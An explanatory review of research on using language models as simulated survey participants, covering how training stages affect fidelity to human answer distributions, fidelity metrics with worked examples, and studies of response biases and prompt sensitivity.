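# How faithfully language models reproduce human behaviour in experiments, and why tuning with human feedback can reduce it

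## Simulated participants, model training and measures of fidelity

A simulated participant is a large language model that a researcher asks to answer a survey or take part in an experiment as a person would. The researcher usually opens the prompt with a description of a person (an age, a party, an income), asks the question in roughly the words that human participants saw, and records the answer. A collection of such answers is called a silicon sample. Where people have already answered the same questions, the researcher can compare the two samples. Researchers have now made such comparisons across the social sciences, and their results disagree a good deal. Part of the reason lies in the models. Most have been trained on human preferences, which makes them better assistants but may make them worse stand-ins for a population. Another reason is that researchers mean quite different things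 when they call a model "faithful" to human behaviour.

The idea of using language models as simulated participants dates from 2022 and early 2023. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to build silicon samples. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) proposed "Turing Experiments", which rerun classic studies on a model. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) compared the models to the idealised agents of economic theory and called them *Homo silicus*. The models used in those first drafts are long out of date, but the methods are still used.

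The description of the person can be thin or thick. Aher and colleagues varied little more than a surname and a title, so that a "Ms. Olson" judged whether a sentence was grammatical. Argyle and colleagues wrote a first-person backstory for each of several thousand real survey respondents, and they had a statistical reason for it. The people whose writing fills the internet are not a fair sample of any country, so a model's unprompted answers mix human views in the wrong proportions. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the votes of a population follow from

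P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories B.

The model supplies only the first factor, how someone with that background votes. The second factor, how common the background is, comes from a representative survey. Using the survey corrects only the mix of people. If the model wrongly predicts how poor Republicans vote, even a perfect set of backstories will reproduce the error. A digital twin uses the most detailed description. Its prompt contains one real person's earlier answers or interview transcript, and researchers compare the model's answers to other questions with that person's own.

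Simulated participants appeal to researchers mainly because they save money and time. Horton and colleagues ran their experiments in minutes for a trivial sum. They recommend simulation chiefly as a pilot, in which a researcher can try out wordings, look for conditions that seem to matter and estimate how many human participants the real study needs. They add that researchers still need to confirm the results with people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes more ambitious proposals to simulate elites and small minorities who seldom answer surveys, to field questionnaires too long for people to sit through, and to question people of the past. A good simulation would be most valuable in these cases, but there are few or no human answers to check it against.

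### What each stage of training rewards

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, points out that such a model continues the user's text rather than answering it. To get a survey answer, the researcher therefore has to write a prompt whose natural continuation is an answer. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, ends the prompt with the word "Answer" and an open bracket, so that a letter almost has to come next. Training at this stage rewards the model for giving high probability to what people wrote. When writers disagree, the best prediction divides probability among their views, which makes a base model a natural candidate for reproducing the spread of opinion, at least among people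 who write.

The next stage is instruction tuning, and its classic description is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This training rewards closeness to the demonstrated answer, which normally shows one way to reply rather than the range of replies that different people would give.

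In the third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the contractors ranked the model's answers instead of writing their own. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, on these rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. They then trained the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these preferences were mostly those of the contractors and the researchers, not "human values" at large. For simulation, it also matters that the contractors judged which reply was better, rather than which they would have given themselves in a survey.

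Direct preference optimisation achieves much the same result more simply, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For each pair of answers, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and does so more strongly where the model had the two in the wrong order. The paper illustrates the purpose of preference tuning with a misconception that half of all people believe, which a good assistant should know about but should not assert in half of its replies. A simulated participant, however, should assert it in half of its replies to match the population.

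Recent training recipes add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document an open family of models that goes through instruction tuning, direct preference optimisation and then this stage. They released the model as it stood after each stage, so other researchers can test the stages one at a time. Most published comparisons could not separate the stages, because they compared a base model with the finished product made from it (a matched pair). Many papers then call all the training in between "instruction tuning" or "alignment". Hu and colleagues, for example, include models that have had preference tuning in their "instruction-tuned" group. A difference within a matched pair is the effect of all the training between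 the two models, so attributing it to RLHF requires further evidence.

### Four things "faithful" can mean

A silicon sample can reproduce human behaviour in several ways, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. In an experiment, for example, half of the participants might read an argument for a carbon tax and half read nothing, before everyone rates the tax from 1 to 7. A silicon sample may reproduce the average effect, with the argument raising the mean rating by as much as it did among people. It may reproduce the spread of answers, with the same share of participants choosing each rating. It may react as people do to changes in the question, such as reversing the order of the options. Or each simulated participant, built from one respondent's data, may give the same rating as that respondent.

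Simulated participants often have the right average but the wrong spread. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) reports results from 34 models on a phonemic fluency task, in which people name as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but none, alone or pooled with others, varied as widely as people do. Researchers could use such a sample to study the typical score, but not to study unusually fluent or halting speakers.

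*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models of that time and found that how closely a model matched human opinion distributions did not indicate whether rewording a question would change its answers as it changes people's. Published polls report how opinion divides on a question as asked, but seldom how the same people would have answered a different wording, so a model could learn the first from its training text without learning the second.

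A model that matches a subgroup's distribution may still be unable to simulate a specific person, as Argyle and colleagues noted from the start. A silicon sample can have exactly the right number of Trump voters and assign the votes to the wrong people. Predicting individuals as accurately as possible can even make the group less realistic. Suppose that nine in ten strong Democrats vote for the Democratic candidate and that a persona prompt tells the model little more than the party. The best guess for every one of them is then a Democratic vote, which is right 90% of the time but produces a group with no dissenters. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) lists some real dissenters from the American election survey of 2016, including a strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Trump, which no model could have inferred from the description.

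People don't always repeat their own answers, which limits how accurately a model can predict them. Some studies therefore divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a respondent repeats 80% of her answers when she retakes a survey two weeks later, and her digital twin matches 68% of her answers, the normalised accuracy is 0.68/0.80, or 85%. This is not the share of answers the twin got right.

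### The measures, and one worked example

Researchers usually measure average effects by the standardised effect size, which is the difference between the mean answers of two groups divided by the standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from the mean). This allows comparison between studies with different scales, but it can be misleading for silicon samples. If an argument moves people's answers by half a point on average and the standard deviation is 1, the effect size is 0.5. If it moves simulated participants' answers by the same amount but their standard deviation is only 0.25, the effect size is 2. The model reproduces the shift exactly, but its standardised effect is four times too large because its answers vary too little.

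Correlation is useful when there are many effects or questions to compare. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the simulated and human values follow a straight-line relationship. It ignores scale, so if every simulated effect were three times the human effect, the correlation would still be 1. Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* reports that the researcher Luke Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the measured effects of 476 treatments, but Hullman and colleagues note that the predicted effects were too large. Such predictions can still help a researcher rank ten messages by how persuasive they are, but not judge whether the best one is worth its cost.

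For whole response distributions, the shares of answers that fall on each option, the standard measure here is total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the human and the simulated share of option i. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap, and it equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the two match. Hu and colleagues chose it partly because it stays finite when a model gives no probability at all to an option that some people picked, a case in which the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite. Its weakness is that it ignores the order of the options. An answer misplaced from "agree" to "strongly agree" costs as much as one misplaced to "strongly disagree". Ahnert and colleagues for that reason switched to another measure, the Wasserstein distance, for questions with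 ordered scales.

Normalised entropy describes how evenly answers are spread within a single distribution:

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

for n options. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers divide evenly. Applied to human answers, it separates questions on which people agree from questions on which they differ. Applied to a model's answers, it shows whether the model is more uniform than people are, though not whether it favours the right option.

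A raw distance is hard to judge without something to compare it with, and Hu and colleagues compare it with ignorance. Their score sets the model's distance from the human answers against that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

S = 100 (1 − TVD(human, model) / TVD(human, uniform))

A score of 100 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than the uniform guess, and a negative score is worse than that.

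Suppose 50% of people choose option A, 30% B and 20% C, while the model's answers split 80/15/5. The differences are 30, 15 and 15 percentage points, which add up to 60, and half of that gives a distance of 0.30. The uniform guess has a distance of 0.167. The model therefore scores 100 × (1 − 0.30/0.167), or −80, even though it ranks the options in the right order.

| Answers to A / B / C | Distance from the human answers | Normalised entropy | Score on this question |
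|---|---|---|---|
| People: 50 / 30 / 20 | 0 | 0.94 | 100 |
| Model: 80 / 15 / 5 | 0.30 | 0.56 | −80 |
| Reversed model: 20 / 30 / 50 | 0.30 | 0.94 | −80 |
| Uniform guess: 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0 |

The reversed model in the third row shows exactly as much disagreement as humans do, but its most common answer is different from theirs. It has the same distance and score as the overconfident model, so telling the two failures apart requires looking at the entropy or at the answers themselves.

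Hu and colleagues modify this formula for the benchmark because it would divide by zero when human answers split evenly and the uniform guess is perfect. They replace the denominator with the average distance of the uniform guess from the human answers over all questions in the same dataset. This changes scores on single questions a great deal. Over the half of the benchmark that covers broad populations, the uniform guess lies 0.335 from the human answers on average. In a dataset with that average, the 80/15/5 model would score about +10 instead of −80. A positive score therefore shows that a model beat the uniform guess only when it is averaged over a dataset, not when it comes from a single question. The benchmark reports such averages, and the best of its 45 models reached 40.8.

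### Getting a distribution out of a model

All of these measures assume that the researcher has a response distribution from the model, and there are three common ways to get one.

In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers as if they came from different people. Tjuatja and colleagues took 50 answers per question. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 1, so that tokens were drawn with the model's own probabilities. The resulting counts are subject to sampling error. With 50 answers, an option with a true share of 50% will typically come out about seven percentage points too high or too low.

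To use token probabilities, the researcher asks the question once and reads the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter. Aher and colleagues point out that these probabilities equal the shares that infinitely many samples would give, so the method costs less than repeated sampling and avoids sampling noise. The researcher needs access to the probabilities, which some companies provide only for the few most likely tokens. The answer letter must also come first in the response, but a tuned model may begin with "My answer is".

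For a verbalised distribution, the researcher asks the model to state in words what percentage of the group would choose each option, such as 45% for A and 30% for B. The model then estimates how the group would answer instead of answering as a member of it.

The method used to obtain a model's answer distribution can reverse the conclusion about its accuracy. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models for the opinions of particular groups and measured the distance from the real ones. The distance was 0.229 for GPT-4's verbalised distributions, 0.550 for its token probabilities and 0.363 for a uniform guess. GPT-4 therefore did better than a uniform guess when judged by its verbalised distributions, but much worse when judged by its token probabilities. A test with a biased coin suggests that the problem lies in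 using token probabilities, not in what the model has learned about the groups. The prompt stated the probability of heads, yet the token probabilities for a simulated flip were far off. The verbalised figures were close, as were sequences of 30 flips that the model wrote out in one reply.

The models in that study are now obsolete, but the gap persists in newer ones. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods using 32 million simulated answers to four political surveys from ten open models, all tuned. For votes in the 2025 German election, verbalised distributions were closer to the human answers than first-token probabilities were, reducing the distance by about 0.30. For the 2016 American vote, the reduction was 0.03, which was not significant. Verbalised distributions did well for groups, but for individual respondents it was generally better to make the model choose one valid option.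 Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, collected verbalised distributions from nine open models, mainly on where travellers would fly. They found that the choice of model changed the percentages more than the wording of the prompt did. Even Llama models of different sizes gave clearly different distributions over the same airports.

Poor token probabilities also make repeated sampling inaccurate, since samples at temperature 1 are drawn from those same probabilities. A researcher who needs separate simulated people can avoid this problem by asking the model for percentages, then drawing individual answers from them with an ordinary random number generator. Meister and colleagues mention this remedy and note that simulations of people did not generally use it.

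The choice between token probabilities and verbalised distributions matters most when comparing base and tuned models. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for base models and asked tuned models for verbalised distributions. This was reasonable because every tuned model that they tested both ways scored much lower on token probabilities, often far below zero. But it means that the tuned model in a matched pair has had more training and has also been given a different task. Using token probabilities for both models would remove the difference in task, but it would judge the tuned model by the method that suits it worst.

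## Do models react to survey wording as people do?

Pollsters have long known that people's answers depend on how a question is worded. For example, fewer people say that the law should forbid something than say that it should not allow it. Survey researchers call such regular shifts response biases. Horton and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to try out wordings before the real study, but they are useful for this only if they share people's response biases. A model that is immune to leading questions would not help the researcher detect them, and one whose answers change over a spelling mistake would show an effect that no human sample will repeat.

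Tjuatja and colleagues tested for both failures in one study, posted in November 2023 and published in a journal in 2024. All the models they tested are now outdated, but later work on yes/no answers still builds on their design.

### Five changes of wording and three kinds of typo

The team altered multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, producing 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions. In 739 pairs, the altered version contains a change that earlier research had found to shift people's answers. The table lists the five kinds of change. The first example comes from the study, and the other four only illustrate the kind of change.

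| Response bias (pairs) | Original and altered question | How people shift | Change measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, or acquiescence (176) | "Are you more a sharer or a receiver of news?" becomes "Wouldn't you say you are more of a sharer?" | Towards the option that the question puts forward | "Yes" to the altered question minus "sharer" in the original |
| Allow/forbid (40) | "Should the law allow this?" becomes "Should the law forbid this?" | More people refuse to allow than agree to forbid | "No" to allowing minus "yes" to forbidding |
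| Response order (271) | The same options in reverse order | In written surveys, towards options near the top | Answers for an option at the top minus answers for it at the bottom |
| Opinion floating (126) | A scale with a middle option gains a "don't know" | Out of the middle option | Middle answers before minus middle answers after |
| Odd/even scale (126) | The same scale loses its middle option | Towards the mild options on either side | Mild answers after minus mild answers before |

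Opinion floating is named after people who have no view on a question. They choose the middle of the scale when there is no "don't know" option, and "don't know" when there is one. If the scale has no middle option, most of them have to pick a side, and they choose the mildest answer on that side.

The other 1,839 pairs contain neutral perturbations, changes that should not affect people's answers. A key typo replaces one letter with another ("recwiver" for "receiver"), a letter swap switches two adjacent letters ("reciever"), and a middle shuffle scrambles the letters between the first and last ("rveceier").

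The test covered nine models. Six were Llama 2 models from Meta, in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), each with a base version and a chat version tuned with RLHF. The seventh, Solar, was an instruction-tuned version of the largest Llama 2. The last two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and its "instruct" variant.

### From 50 answers to a verdict

Each model answered each version of a question 50 times. In an invented example, a model calls itself a sharer of news 20 times out of 50 when given a plain choice, and says "yes" 27 times when asked "Wouldn't you say you are more of a sharer?" That is a rise of 7 answers, or 14 percentage points, in the same direction as people's answers shift. By itself, this is weak evidence, because chance alone typically moves the difference between two sets of 50 answers by up to ten points when opinion is evenly split.

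The researchers therefore averaged the change over all the questions for a bias and used a t-test to ask whether the average could plausibly be zero:

t = mean change / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the changes and n the number of questions. If three more invented questions gave −6, +22 and −2 points, the mean over the four would be +7 and s about 13. That makes t roughly 1.1, far short of the 3.2 that four questions would need for significance at the usual 5% level. The same mean and spread over 176 questions would give a t of 7, which leaves no real doubt.

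A human-like model would show a significant positive change on all five biases and no significant change after any of the typos. If the invented model's "sharer" answers also rose from 20 to 26 when the question contained a typo, and the same happened on average across the whole set, the rise under the leading question would no longer look like a human reaction to being led.

The test checks the direction of the shift in a model's answers, not its size, so a shift of two points passes as well as one of sixty, provided it is significant. For agreement bias, at least, there is a rough human figure for comparison, since the survey researcher Jon Krosnick put the effect at about 10%.

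### What the models of 2023 did

None of the nine models matched people on all five biases, and all of them reacted to neutral changes in the questions. The largest Llama 2 base model came closest to the human pattern.

Tuning seemed to make the Llama 2 models' reactions less like people's. Except with odd/even scales, the chat models reacted less than their base models to the wording changes that affect people's answers. But they reacted more to typos, which people are not sensitive to. In the 2023 preprint, typos had a larger effect on the chat model than on the base model in 23 of the 29 settings compared, and the effect was 81% larger on average. If tuning had simply made the models steadier, typos should have mattered less too.

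Instruction tuning had no clear effect of its own, but the evidence on this is limited. It comes mainly from Solar and the instruct variant of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI never released a base model to compare with the GPT-3.5 variant.

How closely a model matched the public's opinions did not predict whether it reacted to survey wording as people do, so a researcher who checks a silicon sample against published polls learns little about whether it can be used to pilot a questionnaire.

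The study did not ask people the altered questions. It took the expected direction of each human effect from older experiments, which used other questions and other respondents, so "human-like" here means moving in the direction the literature would predict. Some of these effects are more reliable than others, and people might not have changed their answers at all on a given Pew item. The result on RLHF also depends on Llama 2, the only family with matched pairs. Its three sizes come from one company and are closer to one observation than to three. Its chat models had gone through instruction tuning as well as RLHF, so the difference reflects their combined effect.

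*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) points out a separate problem with the items for agreement bias. When a question opens with "wouldn't you", it is not always clear whether "yes" means agreement. The negative form itself also affects human answers. Respondents can arguably also infer from such a question what the questioner hopes to hear, whereas acquiescence in the strict sense is a tendency to endorse whatever statement a question contains. Braun and others have since separated these effects.

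### Newer models and the word "no"

Braun tested five tuned models from 2024 and early 2025 on nearly 38,000 question variations. For example, some versions asked a model to label a contract clause "valid" or "void". Others asked for a yes or no answer to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A human-like model would accept a statement more often when asked whether it agreed with it.

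In English, however, all five models rejected the statement more often, by between 31% and 203%, when the plain choice was replaced with a yes/no question. Most of them also said "no" fairly often when asked whether they disagreed, so Braun concluded that models in English are biased towards the word "no" rather than towards disagreeing. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

Braun's own counts don't support that last step. A model that answers consistently will say "yes" to exactly one of "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?" for each item. Its "yes" answers to the two questions should therefore total 3,394 over the 3,394 English items, and a bias towards "no" would lower that total.

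| Model | Rejects the statement, plain choice | Rejects it, yes/no question | "Yes" to "do you agree?" | "Yes" to "do you disagree?" | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
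| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

Four of the five totals are well above 3,394 and the fifth is just below it. On this comparison most of the models leaned towards "yes", although some of the surplus may come from models that overlooked the "dis" in "disagree". But in every row the models rejected the statement more often than they had in the plain choice, whether they had to answer "no" or "yes" to reject it. That is still the reverse of human acquiescence, and arguably a clearer reversal than the one Braun claimed.

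This finding may not extend to surveys, because all the texts came from legal documents and the questions had correct answers, whereas the surveys in which people show acquiescence mostly ask for attitudes. Models also differ in which answer they favour. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models to judge short inferences, such as whether someone who is "probably" coming to a party "might" come. Most favoured one answer regardless of what the logic required, some "yes" and others "no". These questions also had correct answers, so the results show a habit that could distort survey answers but don't measure how much it does.

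### Stance, position, word and verdict

A model may answer "yes" for several reasons at once: it may hold the view in question, favour the word "yes", favour whichever option the prompt lists first, or tend to affirm any proposition. Only the last corresponds to acquiescence in people. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials.

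The basic step is to ask about the same course of action twice, once as "do you approve?" and once as "do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the share of answers that support the action when "yes" is the supporting answer, and p₋ the share when "no" is. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1  and  bias = p₊ − p₋.

Suppose a model supports the action in 80% of its answers to the first question and 30% of its answers to the second (invented figures again). Its stance is +0.10, barely in favour, and its bias is +0.50 towards "yes". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model firmly supports the action.

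Printing "no" before "yes" in half of the trials then splits the bias toward "yes" into two parts. If the bias is 0.50 with "yes" printed first and 0.10 with "no" printed first, half the difference (0.20) is the effect of being printed first, and half the sum (0.30) is the bias that remains when the order is balanced. The remaining bias still combines a preference for the word "yes" with a tendency to affirm. To separate these, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which letter stood for the affirmative answer. Huang uses the term "verdict attachment" for a model that still affirms both "approve" and "oppose" with these labels.

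The results differed sharply between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91, made up of −0.70 against the word "yes" and −0.21 against the option printed first. Some of its trials were missing from this estimate. Its verdict attachment was close to zero. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an overall bias of only −0.08 but the highest verdict attachment, +0.42, a result that recurred with other sets of labels. Claude Sonnet 5 had a smaller verdict attachment, +0.26. A conventional test with flipped questions would have put Sonnet 4.5 at the bottom of the ranking and Luna near the top, though of the two, only Luna showed something like an agreement bias.

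So some recent models affirm statements regardless of content, as people do. It is less clear whether they do so to the same degree. Luna's +0.42 is large compared with Krosnick's 10%, but the questions were different, and Huang did not measure these biases in people. Huang does cite Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who found that models answer "yes" to both versions of a moral question, or "no" to both, far more often than human sensitivity to framing would explain.

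When models reason before answering, their biases tend to shrink but do not come to match people's. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall bias by 0.70 and Luna's verdict attachment from +0.42 to +0.22, while Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had almost no bias. This helps when a model has to give verdicts, but it makes the model a worse simulated participant, because people do have these biases and a pilot study needs to find them. The paper's remedy, which lets the model state its decision in free text and has a second model classify it, has the same drawback. The stance it recovers agrees well with the model's ratings on graded scales (a median correlation of 0.87), but the method removes the original answer format, and a survey designer may want to know that format's effect.

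### Leading questions and the effect of training

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), a study of 106 models, uses the closest recent equivalent of the "wouldn't you say" questions from 2023. It asks about everyday decisions that have no correct answer, such as what to call a cat. The model has to reply yes or no to "Is Luna the better choice?", to "Luna is the better choice, right?" or to the same sentence ending in "maybe?" Each run also asks about the other option, so that any bias toward one of the two cancels out.

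Adding "right?" to the neutral question lowered agreement by 7 points on average, but the effect shifted from positive to negative between older and newer models. It went from +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Many of the older models' positive effects were too small to be significant, and a test with letters instead of "yes" and "no" suggested that these effects came partly from a tendency to say "yes". In the same test, the newer models still agreed less when asked with "right?".

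The newer models seem to resist a particular wording rather than leading questions in general. "Maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 of the 106 models, by 27 points on average. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher than for the neutral question, and it rose in all models but one. That wording reveals the user's preference at least as plainly as "right?" does. Parikh found no such resistance in four open models with published training stages. This would be consistent with the resistance coming from a training step that those models lack, but the study cannot identify the step.

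The choice of neutral question matters too. When the neutral question named both cats, the average effect of "right?" almost disappeared, at −1.4 points. When it was "Should I go with Luna?", the effect grew to −17 points. Tjuatja and colleagues measured agreement bias against a choice between two named options, so their figures are not directly comparable with these. A change of sign between the two studies would not by itself mean that the models had changed.

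The study also bears on the claim about RLHF, because Parikh ran the cat-naming items and the rest on open models at successive stages of training, among them two from the Olmo 3 family. If tuning dulled the response to leading questions, as it appeared to do in Llama 2, the effect of "right?" should shrink from the base model to the finished one. It did not shrink in any of the four cases:

| Model | "Right?" against neutral, base | "Right?" against neutral, finished | "Maybe?" against "right?", base | "Maybe?" against "right?", finished |
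|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | +9 | +16 | −3 | +13 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −1 | +9 | +5 | +10 |
| Tulu 3 8B | +3 | +4 | −4 | +22 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | −1 | +9 | 0 | +28 |

The increases in the first pair of columns are small, and their margins of error overlap. The difference in the second pair is clearer, since every finished model reliably distinguished between a confident and a tentative user and no base model did. In the three cases with a model from each stage, this difference had already appeared after instruction tuning, before any preference tuning, so these results don't support attributing it to RLHF.

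Later studies therefore support only part of the 2023 pattern. Models still do not react to agreement wording as people do. Answers in Braun's study moved the wrong way, and the models in Huang's and Parikh's studies differ from one another far too much for all of them to resemble the same public. But the drop in responsiveness to such wording after preference tuning seems specific to Llama 2, or to the questions used to test it, since these four newer models became more responsive during training if they changed at all. None of the later studies repeated the typo test, so that finding still rests on Llama 2. Larger comparisons of matched pairs have mostly examined how answers are distributed rather than how they shift with the wording.

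## How much answers change with the prompt

A researcher questioning a simulated participant has to choose the order and labels of the options, the wording of the instructions and the description of the persona. Many of these choices don't change the meaning of the question. If they still change the answers, part of any result comes from the prompt, and another researcher with an equally sensible prompt may get a different result.

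### The order of the options

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. They asked each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times with each of a series of changes, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The prompts contained no persona and told the model to reply only with the label of one option. All nine models date from 2024 and are now obsolete.

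Every model chose an option more often when it was last in the list than when it was first. If "very important" came first in the original list, for instance, it came last in the reversed one. Moving an option from first to last increased the number of answers choosing it by between 5% and 189% in eight of the models and by 2,027% in Llama-3.1-8B. The median increase across the nine models was 82%. The increase for Llama-3.1-8B is so large because the model rarely chose the option when it was first. It gave at most 1,550 answers in each condition (62 questions, 25 times each), so a count that grew 21-fold must have started below 73, or under 5% of the answers.

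Reversing the list also moved "don't know" from the bottom to the top. In Llama-3.1-8B the share of "don't know" and invalid replies fell from 19% to 2%, and in Qwen2.5-7B from 40% to 8%. This fits a preference for the last option, but it also means some of the extra "very important" answers probably replaced a "don't know" rather than another opinion.

People favour the early options only in written surveys. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, they tend to favour the late ones. Models receive the options as text, so the natural comparison is with people who read them, but all nine models leaned towards the late options. Rupprecht and colleagues instead compare the models to people in oral surveys. Like Tjuatja and colleagues, they took the human pattern from older research, so their experiment did not measure a human effect to compare with the 82%.

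Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 favoured the first option, so a preference for the last option does not hold for all language models. They showed each model three sets of items, such as three groups of countries, and asked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. The sets were drawn at random, so an unbiased model would pick each position and each label half of the time. GPT-4 chose the first-listed of the two options in 63% of cases, and when they were labelled B and C it chose B in 74%. With the most ordinary prompt, where B came first and the question asked which set was "closer", it chose B in 92% of cases.

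Their design separates the effect of an option's label from the effect of its position, which are usually mixed because option A normally comes first. Replacing the letters with symbols such as % and * weakened GPT-4's preference for one label over the other but strengthened the order effect. GPT-4 chose the first option 73% of the time instead of 54%. Researchers who try to remove one of these biases can therefore make the other worse.

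The Llama 3.1 family leaned towards the first option in this experiment and towards the last in the World Values Survey questions. The tasks differ in many ways (two options instead of a scale, similarity instead of values), and nobody has shown which difference matters, so researchers can't correct for order by subtracting a known amount. Order also affected a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaned against whichever answer came first in the prompt in Huang's test with yes/no questions.

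Order effects can also make a model appear to have a political or social identity. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on questions from the American census bureau and found that answers depended on the order and labels of the options, with a bias towards the letter A. When the order was randomised to cancel this bias, the answers were split almost evenly over the options, whatever the size of the model. A model that answers at random will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided, which may fully explain some earlier claims that models "represent" one group better than another.

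Brucks and Toubia propose asking every question in all the versions and combining the results. Taking the majority answer over their 32 prompts split the choice between the two random sets 50–50 for both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. A silicon sample needs a slightly different procedure, because a majority vote leaves one answer per question and discards the spread of answers. Pooling the answers from all the orders would balance the positions and keep that spread.

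### Which changes matter most

Rupprecht and colleagues' other changes ranged from typos ("Would bou say it is very imporcant") to an emotional appeal about the importance of the research. For each change, they measured the share of questions on which a model's 25 answers split in exactly the same proportions as before.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, ran a similar test on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most random variation, and measured the share of prompt versions on which a model gave its most common answer. A score of 1 means no version changed the answer. Half of their question sets tested factual knowledge, such as school science, and half asked for beliefs, with some questions taken from the World Values Survey.

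The table's first column of figures shows averages across the nine models in the 2025 study. The other two columns come from the 2026 study.

| Change to the prompt | Questions with unchanged answers | Consistency, belief questions | Consistency, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question and reversed options | 28% | – | – |
| Reworded question | 36% | – | – |
| Options in another order | 37% | 0.33 | 0.49 |
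| Scale with an even number of points | 40% | – | – |
| Typos with wrong letters | 40–41% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Typos with swapped letters | 50% | – | – |
| Synonyms | 50% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Emotional appeal | 52% | – | – |
| "Don't know" removed | 54% | – | – |
| Layout (spacing, separators, capitals) | – | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Other labels for the options | – | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Reworded instructions | – | 0.89 | 0.94 |

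In both studies, reordering the options changes answers the most or nearly the most, but Kamal and colleagues may overstate how much more it matters than other prompt changes. They explain how they translated substitute labels back to the original options, but for reordered options they mention only keeping track of the correct answer, which belief questions don't have. If they compared the letters a model chose instead of the contents of those options, a model that gave the same opinion under a new letter would count as inconsistent. This is a real possibility because they also report low consistency on factual questions, where a competent model should keep finding the right answer.

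Models answered belief questions less consistently than factual ones overall (0.79 against 0.85). The two kinds differed little when words were replaced with synonyms, but changes in layout lowered consistency much more on belief questions. Kamal and colleagues suggest that having a correct answer keeps responses to factual questions stable, whereas on a matter of opinion a model may treat the wording or the labels as a hint about how to reply. This is a problem for simulated surveys, which mostly ask for opinions.

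Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models give steadier answers, and the trend is clear within the Llama family. Averaged over the ten changes, the 70-billion-parameter model kept its answers on 62% of questions, the 8-billion model on 25%, and the two smallest on 13% and 6%. However, Mistral-7B, which is a tenth of the size of the largest Llama model, kept its answers on 63%.

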